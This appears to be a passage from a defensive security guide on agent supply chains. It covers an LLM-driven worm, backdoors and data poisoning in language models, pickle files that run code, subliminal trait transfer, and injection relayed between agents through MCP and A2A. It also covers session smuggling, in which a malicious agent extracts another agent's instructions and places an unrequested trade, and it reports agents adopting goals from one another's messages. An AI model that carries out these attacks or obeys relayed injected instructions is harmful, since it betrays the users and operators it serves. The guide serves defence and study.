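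The malware also stole passwords and keys by ordinary means, so the refusals limited the damage only slightly. Hive Pro reports that more than 1,700 users were affected and at least 6,700 private code repositories were made public. The malicious versions were available for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025).

The following month, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm without help from AI. It stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to add itself to other packages those developers maintained. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. Both attacks give operators reason to keep publishing tokens and coding agents with broad permissions off any machine that installs outside code.

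### A worm that attacks computers

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to break into computers. The team, led from the University of Toronto, planted common security flaws in each of 33 machines on an isolated network and released the worm there. In 15 seven-day runs, it took control of an average of 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4.

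An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching a few flaws can stop it. This one examined each machine and devised an attack to suit it. It used a freely available model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and ran it on machines it had captured. It also read public warnings about three flaws disclosed after the model was trained, and exploited those flaws.

The relevant defences against the worm are fast patching and dividing the network so that one captured machine can't reach the rest. Message filters and warnings in instruction files don't stop it, because it doesn't work by persuading other AI systems. The researchers gave it no means of hiding, so a real attacker's version might be harder to notice.

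### Vetting code before use

A person or a separate program should vet code from a supplier by following the steps below, in order, before the code reaches the ordering system. The purchasing agent should not do the vetting, because it reads the supplier's messages, which may be part of the attack.

**The company should establish the code's origin and check its signature.** A digital signature shows that someone with a particular key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show that the code is safe, and a thief who has the key can sign malware. To know whose key it is, the company should get the supplier's public key through a channel it already trusts, such as a phone number from a company register. If the key arrives in the same message as the script, a valid signature shows only that both came from the same party.

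To **pin the version**, the company records a cryptographic hash of the approved file, a short code that changes if any character in the file changes, and its software refuses to run anything with a different hash. The company should do the same for every package the script depends on. Each new version then needs a new review. A rule against installing any version less than a day old would have kept out the malicious Nx releases, though urgent security fixes need an exception. Pinning doesn't cover material the code downloads while running, such as the product list Unit 42 found.

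**A reviewer should read the installation steps and the instructions**, looking for extra programs to install, commands to paste, password-protected archives, long passages of encoded text and changes to an agent's settings. Guo and colleagues found one skill that added a command to a coding agent's settings, so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code. A skill can also contain instructions to download another skill, as *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) warns, and the second one needs the same review.

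An AI reviewer can help read the code, but the code's author can try to influence the reviewer through comments, which are notes in a program that the computer ignores. Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025), in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, inserted a plainly malicious function into programs that a team of agents was writing. With GPT-4.1-mini, a dedicated security reviewer caught the function every time. When the researchers added a comment with false examples of how to judge code, 72% of the attacks got through. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, old model and the programs were very short, so the rates may not carry over to other systems. Still, having the reviewer read the code again with the comments removed takes little extra work.

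**Scanning**

Guo and colleagues ran scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most downloaded harmless ones. Most of the malicious skills were made for the test, and the researchers confirmed in a sandbox that each of these did what its label said.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Caught among the 703 real ones | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model | 93% | 98% | 37% |
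| AI-Infra-Guard | 87% | 74% | 16% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29% | 77% | 2% |
| VirusTotal | 22% | 88% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal did far better on the real skills because most of them delivered known kinds of malware. The best scanner overall, Sentry's with a language model, caught 98% of malicious skills but also flagged 23% of harmless ones. The paper's abstract says the best scanner's performance collapsed on attacks made through instructions, but in the paper's results Sentry's scanner caught 98% of these too. The drop was mainly among the other scanners.

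False alarms matter more when malicious skills are rare. If three skills in 1,000 are malicious, Sentry's scanner would probably catch all three but also flag more than 230 harmless ones. Marketplaces may have the same problem. *Context Matters* (2026) notes that ClawHub's automatic checks marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, while another marketplace's checks marked 6%. Requiring two scanners to agree reduces false alarms but usually misses far more attacks. It therefore makes sense to examine flagged skills more closely and to do the test run even when a scan finds nothing.

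**The tester should run the script in a disposable sandbox with dummy credentials**, such as invented passwords and keys, and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. An attempt to send a dummy key anywhere is clear evidence of theft. The test has to include the script's normal job, because the backdoor in the betting tools opened only during a search. The tester should also change the clock and repeat the run, since some malware waits for a particular date. A skill needs a further test with an agent using it. In sandbox runs by Guo and colleagues, attacks in code left a median of seven matching traces, such as file changes and network connections. Attacks through instructions left no such traces, so a second model had to judge the agent's behaviour.

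**Permissions should be granted one at a time.** If the script starts contacting an undocumented address the day after it gets network access, the cause is easy to find. Unit 42 recommends comparing all outgoing connections with the documentation. Each permission should go to the script's own restricted account, so that the script doesn't inherit all the agent's permissions.

Software can enforce part of this sequence. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) describes a system in which agents sign their requests and code must pass three checks before it runs: a search for dangerous commands, a comparison against a list of permitted operations, and confirmation that the sandbox blocks access to files and the network. These checks suit short calculations, but a connector that has to contact a supplier would need a specific exception.

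### The supplier's connector script

The company should first ask whether it needs the connector script, which only brings current prices into the ordering system. The supplier could send the prices in the five-field format instead, or the company could write its own connector to the supplier's price service. Either choice removes the risk of running the supplier's code.

If the company does want the supplier's script, the procedure might look like this:

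| Step | What the company does | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Confirms the sender and the signing key by phone | The supplier doesn't recognise the script |
| Version | Records the hash of the script and of each package it uses | The script updates itself |
| Reading | Checks every command, download and file path | A "helper" program, encoded text or any mention of AGENTS.md |
| Scan | Runs two scanners of different kinds | An unexplained flag |
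| Test run | Uses a copy of the ordering system with invented prices and a dummy key | Contact with any address except the price service |
| Permissions | Allows it to reach the price service, then to write to a holding table | A request to read stock levels, maximum prices or other suppliers' prices |

The holding table keeps the script away from the ordering system. The company's own program checks each new price against the accepted range before copying it into that system. The script can run without the purchasing agent's credentials, and the agent doesn't need permission to change it. If the supplier's agent later sends an "urgent fix", the new file goes through the same steps.

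### What checking cannot guarantee

No scanner can be right about every program. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved this in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984), in which he defined a virus as a program that infects others by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof works by contradiction. Suppose there is a perfect detector, *D*, which takes any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus. Someone could then write a program *V* that runs *D* on *V* itself and does the opposite of what the answer implies:

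- If *D* answers "virus", *V* stops without copying itself, so it is not a virus.
- If *D* answers "not a virus", *V* copies itself into another program, so it is a virus.

Either answer is wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

The proof rules out only a detector that gives a definite, correct answer for every possible program. A checker that may also answer "unsure" can avoid the contradiction. If it approves only scripts simple enough to analyse completely, it need never approve a virus, though it will also reject some harmless scripts. A price connector can be simple enough to pass. VirusTotal missed 78% of the malicious skills because it mostly looks for known malware, not because of the theorem, so better scanners can still reduce such errors. A sandbox doesn't have to classify the script. If the sandbox has no route to the payroll system, the script can't reach that system, whether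 or not it is a virus.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a different limit in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the form that the computer runs. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a backdoor when it translated the program that checks users' passwords, and added both of these alterations when it translated a new copy of the compiler. He could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code, because the altered compiler would put them back. Someone who read all the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong.

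In 2015, the XcodeGhost attackers distributed a tampered copy of Apple's development tools, which added malicious code to the apps that developers built with it. Reading source code therefore can't show that a finished program is safe if the reader did not control the build.

Several parties can also check a build by compiling the same source code independently and comparing the results bit by bit. To check the compiler itself, David A. Wheeler proposed diverse double-compiling. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the final file matches the suspect compiler exactly, the suspect contains nothing that its source code doesn't, unless the second compiler has the same hidden alteration. The method requires builds that give identical output every time.

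The company can mostly avoid Thompson's problem with the connector. If the script is in a language such as Python, the company can read the same text that its computer runs, and the supplier has no control over the company's copy of Python. The risk returns if the script comes with a compiled component. The company should then ask for the source code and build the component itself, or refuse it.

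## Checking model files and training data from another system

Some weeks after the connector script, the supplier sends its forecasting model. A reviewer can read a script, but a model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training, and nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading them. The weights may contain a backdoor, and the file that stores them may contain code that runs when a program opens it. The company can avoid both problems by training its own model, but manipulated records from the supplier can still give that model unwanted behaviour.

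### Model files that run code

Python programs often save objects in a format called pickle. PyTorch, one of the main toolkits for building AI models, adopted it for model files in 2018 (Liu, Meng and colleagues, *The Art of Hide and Seek*, 2025). A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out. The instructions can fetch a Python function by name and call it. Legitimate files use this to rebuild tables of weights, but an attacker can write a file that calls a function to run system commands. Those commands run while the file loads, before the model has predicted anything.

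The safetensors format removes this danger because it has no instruction for calling a function. A safetensors file has a header, which gives the name, size and number type of each table of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, or against scripts and packages that come with the model. Pickle is still common among the most popular models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, according to *PickleBall* (2025).

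Scans of Hugging Face have found few malicious models. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one scan that found 91 among about 760,000 models and another that found 14 among 12,793. These are minimum figures, because scanners miss some attacks. Many scanners look for the names of dangerous functions, but attackers can use other functions that do the same thing. Liu and colleagues found 133 of these in common Python libraries, and the best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of them. They also found 22 routes by which five AI toolkits load pickle data, 19 of which existing scanners overlooked.

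Pradhan and colleagues built 3,000 malicious models designed to evade detection, then ran five tools on them and on 3,000 popular harmless models.

| Tool | Malicious models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 0% | 0% |
| Fickling | 100% | 94% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 68% | 2% |
| ModelTracer | 89% | 0% |

PickleScan and ModelScan are still of some use despite the zeros, since both caught some older attacks in the same study. Fickling flagged so many harmless models that using it is almost the same as refusing all pickle files. ModelTracer did best overall, but it needs a sandbox because it loads the file and records what the file makes the computer do.

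PyTorch's restricted loader, which is on by default, allows only listed functions. It caught every model in two of the three groups of attacks, so those attacks could work only if the victim switched it off. It caught just 4% of the third group, but those attacks required the victim to first install a package supplied with them. Some honest providers also ask users to switch the loader off or install extra packages, so users may not find these requests strange. Either request is a good reason not to load a file from an unknown supplier.

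PickleBall is less restrictive. It analyses the software library that a model uses and permits only the functions the library needs. In its tests, it blocked all known attacks and still loaded most harmless models. The company can avoid the problem more simply by accepting only safetensors files and writing the loading code itself.

### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to a model's training data, each pairing a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share.

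In one study, researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, about one six-hundredth of the share assumed in earlier work.

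The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed roughly as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The model still behaved normally without the trigger, so a standard test of its quality would have missed the backdoor.

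Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and not very useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive later safety training, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The figure of 250 applies to language models of these sizes, not to a small forecasting model. Even for a forecasting model, though, a low percentage of suspect data is weak reassurance. The purchasing company's percentage may not even be low, because all the records about a supplier's deliveries could come from that supplier.

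### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on three signs that Microsoft found in poisoned models:

- The trigger captures the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the output much less varied.
- The model has memorised some of its poisoned training examples. When Microsoft prompted models with the special markers that normally begin a conversation, they often reproduced fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
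- Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In some models a single token was enough.

The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then picks out fragments that might be triggers. It tests each fragment for these signs and returns a ranked list. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with one fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

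The method requires the weights, so it can't check a model available only through someone else's service. It may also miss triggers that aren't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor. The test covered only the first step, but the later steps depend on what that step finds.

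Other methods examine the model's weights or internal activity. In a worked example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the trigger was "Quartz ledger:". A program that analysed the weights of the model's early layers ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens, though it was given no hint that a backdoor existed. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites detectors that use a model's internal activity to identify when a known type of backdoor is about to act, with an AUC above 0.99 in controlled tests. Such a detector could stop the harmful output even if nobody had found the trigger.

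All these tools are for language models. A model that predicts delivery times from a part number and a date has no conversation markers and no memorised text to reproduce, so Microsoft's scanner would not help with it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm adds a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* and show that such a backdoor can be undetectable to the bank under standard cryptographic assumptions.

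In their definition, the attacker trains a classifier $\tilde h$, which answers +1 or −1, and keeps a secret key *bk*. The key turns any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* that gets the opposite answer:

$$x' = \text{Activate}(x; bk), \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can be undetectable in two versions of this sense.

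One version works for any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The altered model checks whether part of the input contains a valid signature and, if so, reverses its answer. Nobody without the signing key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This guarantee applies only if the bank can query the model but not look inside it.

The other version holds even if the bank has all the weights and training data. The attacker uses the correct training method on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one layer of random units, but not neural networks in general. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Like Cohen's proof about computer viruses, it rules out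 a general guarantee but not useful checks.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. One is further training, but they show that signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can break the trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input. A client could also supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the firm trained the model correctly, but this is expensive and doesn't help if the client relies on the firm to design the training.

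Poisoned data gives an attacker less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can teach a model the trigger only through the labels on its training examples. If the training succeeds, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can use the same training method to learn the trigger condition. The attacker therefore can't teach a condition that is too hard for this defender to learn. In experiments with four language models, no backdoor both worked well for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

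In the proof, the defender has those labelled examples, but in practice they are hard to get before an incident. Even so, Kaneko's result gives the purchasing company a reason to prefer data to a finished model. Goldwasser's backdoors require control of the weights and the random numbers, which a supplier has when it trains the model but not when it only sends records.

### Subliminal learning

Training data can also pass on a trait without mentioning it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with three small open models.

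Each test starts with two copies of the same model. The researchers instruct one copy, the teacher, to love something, such as owls or a particular politician, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter keeps only correctly formatted numbers, and the other copy, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. A control student trains on numbers from a copy that received no such instruction. The researchers then ask both students about their favourites.

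With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student whose teacher had instructions to love Trump named him in about 78%. Yet the training data contained only numbers, so a person checking it would have seen no suspicious content. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a trait-carrying teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, with an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

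The effect varies with the model, the trait and the type of data. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. The effect was weaker when teachers produced chess moves instead of numbers, and Ministral8B, a model from a different developer, showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models with this set-up, and none for a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a preference appeared in 90.8% of a student's answers after training on random numbers and in 63.1% after training on gibberish. Transfer through medical text was weaker.

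The effect normally requires the student to start from the same base model as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it between different base models. They attribute this to the way models with the same starting weights respond similarly to training, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves towards the teacher's other behaviour.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, the fine-tuning method most of these experiments used, which trains a small set of added weights. *Beyond Owls* (2026), however, reports that subliminal learning can transfer backdoors and learned abilities as well as preferences.

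A company that has to fine-tune a model on another system's output could first check the data for a hidden instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method, SALVE, that approximately recovered the teacher's hidden instruction from the number lists, even when students trained on the lists showed little change. Choosing a different base model from the one that produced the data is simpler, if the supplier is honest about which model that was.

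### Hidden preferences passed on in conversation

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether a similar effect could spread between agents without any training. They first tried every three-digit number in a model's instructions and noted which ones made it favour a certain animal. An instruction to love 613, for instance, made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to choose lions. They then put six agents in a chain and told only the first to love the number and spread that love. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

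The preference reached the end of the chain but weakened along the way. After conversations about the strongest number, the last agent named lions 9.4 times as often as an agent that had talked to nobody. Talking about any numbers caused some of that increase. With conversations about random numbers as the baseline, the last agent named lions 6.3 times as often for the strongest number and about twice as often on average. Across ten animals, the difference from that baseline was statistically significant for nine at the third agent but only three at the sixth.

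The effect on honesty was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers that had made the first agent answer factual questions more accurately with numbers that had made it less accurate. By the third agent, accuracy differed between the two groups by an average of 0.4 percentage points. Talking about any of these numbers lowered accuracy much more, from 78.7% to about 74%. A later version of *Thought Virus* replaces "viral misalignment" in its title with "subliminal biases", which fits these results better.

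For the purchasing agent, this risk is minor compared with an ordinary injection. The link between a number and an animal is specific to each model, so the attacker would need to know which model the agent uses, and a finance agent on another model probably wouldn't pick up the preference. A filter that searches for mentions of lions would miss the messages, but a supplier's agent that keeps saying it loves 613 is easy to notice, and a fixed message format would block such statements.

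### Whether to load the forecasting model

The company should not load the supplier's forecasting model. Using a safetensors file and its own loading code would protect the company against malicious code, but there is no comparable protection against a backdoor in the weights. The supplier also has a motive to make its deliveries look faster than they are, and the company can get the forecasts in safer ways.

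Testing can rule out only the simplest backdoors. Suppose the model takes a part number, a quantity and a date, and the company buys 5,000 different parts in quantities up to 10,000. That gives about 18 billion combinations for one year. At a million predictions a second, the company could try them all in about five hours and look for sudden jumps between similar orders. If the model also takes a price in cents, with 100,000 possible values, the same test takes about 58 years, which is too long to be a practical way to find a trigger hidden in the last digits of the price.

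The supplier could send a table of forecasts instead, with one row for each part, month and size of order. For 5,000 parts, 12 months and five sizes, that is 300,000 rows. The company can check it the same way as the price list. A table can't run code, and it can't hide a response to a secret combination of digits, because every forecast is visible. The forecasts may still be false, but the company can compare them with actual deliveries.

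For parts it buys regularly, the company can train a simple model on its own records of when goods arrived. It should use the supplier's records only to fill gaps, label them as the supplier's, and train one version of the model with them and one without. If the two versions disagree sharply about particular parts, someone should check the supplier's records for those parts. Falsified dates are a much more likely problem here than subliminal learning, because a new forecasting model doesn't share starting weights with any of the supplier's models.

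If the company has a strong reason to use the supplier's model anyway, it should run the model in a sandbox without network access, round quantities and prices before the model receives them, and accept only a whole number of days as output. Rounding removes triggers hidden in the last digits, but not triggers designed to survive rounding. The ordering system should treat each forecast as a claim by the supplier, and should never place an order, or cancel one with the supplier's competitors, based on a forecast alone.

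## Judging whether a counterpart is compromised

The supplier's message, script and forecasting model can all pass inspection even if an attacker controls the agent that sent them. To judge that agent, the company has to find out who runs it, what software it is running and whether its current context is clean. Each question needs its own evidence, because the real supplier's agent can be running genuine software and still have read a poisoned document an hour ago.

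| Question | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent? | A signed identity | Whether someone else now controls it |
| What software is it running? | Attestation | What the software has read since it started |
| Is its context clean? | Its behaviour | An infection that has not acted yet |

### What a signed identity establishes

Agents from different companies can find and contact one another through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, counts more than 150 supporting organisations. An agent that wants to delegate work first reads the other agent's Agent Card, a file that lists that agent's name, address, skills and login requirements.

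The publisher can sign the card, though A2A does not require it. According to *card signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, a signature ties the card's contents to a key the reader already trusts. The reader can then detect an altered or substituted card, even one that has passed through a registry. An encrypted connection doesn't provide this protection, because it authenticates only the connection.

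As with the connector script, the company should get the supplier's key through a separate channel. A signature can include a web address for downloading the key, and a forger can put their own key at an address they control.

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, looked for attacks that remain possible when every participant follows the protocol. They turned the A2A specification into a map of 37 states and the transitions between them, and assumed everyone had switched on every optional safeguard, including card signing. Language models did much of the search. Experts rejected four of the 15 distinct candidate weaknesses, leaving 11.

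A signature confirms who published a card but not that the agent has the skills listed there. A dishonest agent could advertise expertise in customs forms, collect confidential order details and return invented paperwork without breaking any rule.

A2A also identifies only the immediate caller. Suppose the supplier's agent passes a delivery to a freight firm's agent, which asks for a password to the company's delivery portal. The request comes through the supplier's agent and looks like the supplier's own, so the company can't tell which agent asked for the password. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that records the whole chain of delegation.

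Another of the weaknesses is that A2A gives each continuing conversation an identifier but no owner. A different customer of the same supplier who learned the identifier could add messages to the purchasing agent's conversation, get replies that draw on its history and contaminate the context that shapes later answers. Checking the supplier's signed card would not reveal this, because the card would still be accurate.

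The card can also carry an attack. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) shows that when a model reads cards to choose which agent gets a job, instructions in a card can influence the model. A conventional program should therefore check the card and give the model only the fields it needs.

### What attestation adds

An agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026). Attestation addresses this by giving cryptographic evidence of which software a remote machine is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer that even the operating system can't tamper with. Phones use TEEs to protect cryptographic keys (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026).

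If the supplier's agent ran in a TEE, the check would work like this:

1. As the software loads, the TEE computes a measurement, typically a chain of hashes of the loaded code.
2. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer.
3. The company checks the signature and compares the measurement with an approved value.

A match is evidence that the machine started with the approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the TEE, on how current the approved values are and on trust in the hardware maker. Unless someone also reviews the software behind the approved value, the company learns only that the supplier is running software the supplier chose.

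*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a related check inside an agent system. Just before each run, the software compares the agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions, and refuses to run the agent if anything differs. This would catch a replaced tool or an edited system prompt. The checks are simple comparisons within one program, without signed reports. The system does not repeat them when the request later reaches agents in another organisation.

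An infection can leave the model, tools and system prompt unchanged, because the hostile text may be in an email, a memory entry or the conversation itself. The company has no approved value to check these against, since an agent's context is supposed to change with every message. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the same limit more generally, noting that a trusted execution environment (TEE) runs whatever code it receives and can't establish that the agent's intent is legitimate.

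Attestation could still narrow the problem if the supplier started a fresh agent for each negotiation, with an empty memory and instruction files covered by the measurement. A worm stored in one of those files would change the measurement. The company would then have to worry only about what the agent had read since it started, including the supplier's documents and the company's own messages.

### Attacks that pass through trusted links

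Knowing who sent a message can make the recipient less careful with it. In October 2026, news outlets reported that the independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had demonstrated attacks that exploit this. A hostile instruction enters one agent, which passes it to the next as an ordinary task. Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* that the second agent may check a request from a trusted internal component less strictly than one from outside. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) lists Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7 and the US federal government among the organisations linked to the systems he used.

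The underlying research is several months older. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, defines the attack as entering through one protocol and using the trust between protocols to reach abilities available only through another. Mohiuddin, writing as Syed (2026), set out the steps in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a June draft for the internet's main standards body. MCP is a widely used standard for connecting an agent to tools and data.

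In the draft's sequence, an agent reads a hostile instruction and uses an MCP tool on an internal service. It then delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which trusts the task as much as it trusts the first agent. The second agent then negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. In the purchasing example, the finance agent might refuse a supplier's request to change a bank account number but accept the same request from the purchasing agent.

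The published flaws are more limited than the headlines suggest. Google's MCP Toolbox could follow a redirect to an internal network address, a flaw that Google rated 8 out of 10 for severity and fixed in version 1.5.0. A flaw in a Rapid7 tool, rated 2.7, let an attacker insert data into a query. These flaws increase the damage a relayed instruction can do, but they are in the tools and don't show how often one agent passes an instruction to another. Syed doesn't give a rate for that either, and calls movement across protocols an area for further analysis.

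Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers the attack essentially a form of prompt injection. That seems right, and the attack closely resembles the "boundary laundering" that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents running CaMeL. An outside attacker may not be necessary, since OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its own agents had adopted goals from one another's messages.

A verified identity still helps identify which supplier a suspicious message should count against, but it should not determine what the message can trigger. The finance agent should require separate authorisation for a new bank account number even when the number comes from the purchasing agent.

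### Hidden instructions within a session

A compromised counterpart can also mislead an agent gradually over a conversation. Unit 42 demonstrated this in October 2025 and called it agent session smuggling. A financial assistant used A2A to ask a research assistant for market news. The research assistant, which Unit 42 had made malicious, sent extra messages before returning the news.

In the first demonstration, those messages looked like clarifying questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually disclosing its instructions, its tool list and its earlier conversation with the user. The log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer. In the second, the extra messages got the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had not asked for. In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably have seen only the news summary.

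Unit 42 had not seen the attack outside its own tests. Its two demonstrations show that the attack needs no flaw in A2A, but they are too few to establish a success rate. The researchers recommend signed cards to prevent impersonation, but say signing doesn't stop an attacker from taking over a trusted agent. For sensitive actions, they advise asking the user for approval through a channel the model can't influence, such as a push notification.

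### Signs in the counterpart's behaviour

The company can examine what the supplier's agent asks for and how it answers. It can't inspect the agent itself, because A2A is designed to hide each agent's reasoning, memory and tools from the other.

Unit 42 suggests recording the purpose of the original request, comparing each later message with it, and ending the session if the conversation moves too far from that purpose. Unit 42 does not measure how well this works. Clarifying questions are probably a weak point, because a supplier's question about the buyer's budget is close in meaning to a request for a price. A stricter check would list in advance what a supplier needs to quote: the part number, the quantity and the delivery address. Software could then flag any question about something else, and any exchange that takes far more messages than usual.

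Some requests are stronger evidence of compromise than a change of subject. A supplier has almost no reason to ask which tools the purchasing agent has, or to suggest a new line for AGENTS.md. A request to copy a passage in full is weaker evidence, because legal terms and safety notices often have to be copied word for word.

Planted test data can reveal leaks. The company could give each supplier a slightly different delivery reference, such as a made-up warehouse code. If one supplier's code turns up in a message from another, information has leaked, although an employee could have leaked it. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) lists an evaluation tool, MCPHunt, that tracks data across the boundaries between MCP servers in this way. The company can also test its own side by putting a false maximum price of €41.37 in the purchasing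 agent's context. An offer of exactly €41.37 would suggest that the agent had disclosed it. Neither marker should be able to trigger a real order.

The purchasing agent can test a supplier's agent with challenge questions, to which the company already knows the answer. It might ask when the supplier delivered last month's order, or repeat a question in a new session to see whether the answer changes. A wrong or inconsistent answer may mean the conversation is contaminated, but ordinary model errors produce the same result. Asking the supplier's agent whether it is compromised is nearly useless, since an attacker who controls its answers can make it say no. The company should also not send it a trial injection without the supplier's permission, because the supplier's monitoring would reasonably treat that as an attack.

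*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes including behaviour in the attestation. Its system, AEGIS, is for agents on shared supercomputers. It derives limits from the job an agent is permitted to do, attests whether the agent's actions stay within them, and looks for related activity among agents across the cluster. The supplier would have to run such a system on its own machines, where the actions are visible, and send the company the result.

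### Comparing agents across a network

Some infections are easier to recognise from several agents' messages than from one agent's. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that examines a team's whole conversation after every round. It represents the team as a graph, with agents as points and messages as the lines between them, and converts the text of each agent's statements and messages into numbers. A graph neural network, a model that combines information about each point with information from its neighbours, then estimates the chance that each agent is under attack. If it flags an agent, the system blocks that agent's outgoing messages in the next round.

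The researchers trained the detector on teams of GPT-4o-mini agents and tested it on teams in which some agents were told to spread wrong answers, or had received manipulated tool results or false memories. In the memory attacks, most of its accuracy scores for other models were above 75%, and in teams where agents played different roles they were above 80%.

The table gives examples of the share of agents behaving wrongly or maliciously after three rounds of discussion.

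| Team and attack | Without G-Safeguard | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, star layout, wrong answers | 74% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, star layout, wrong answers | 41% | 29% |
| 65 agents | 51% | 12% |
| 80 agents | 23% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, star layout, tool attack | 17% | 25% |

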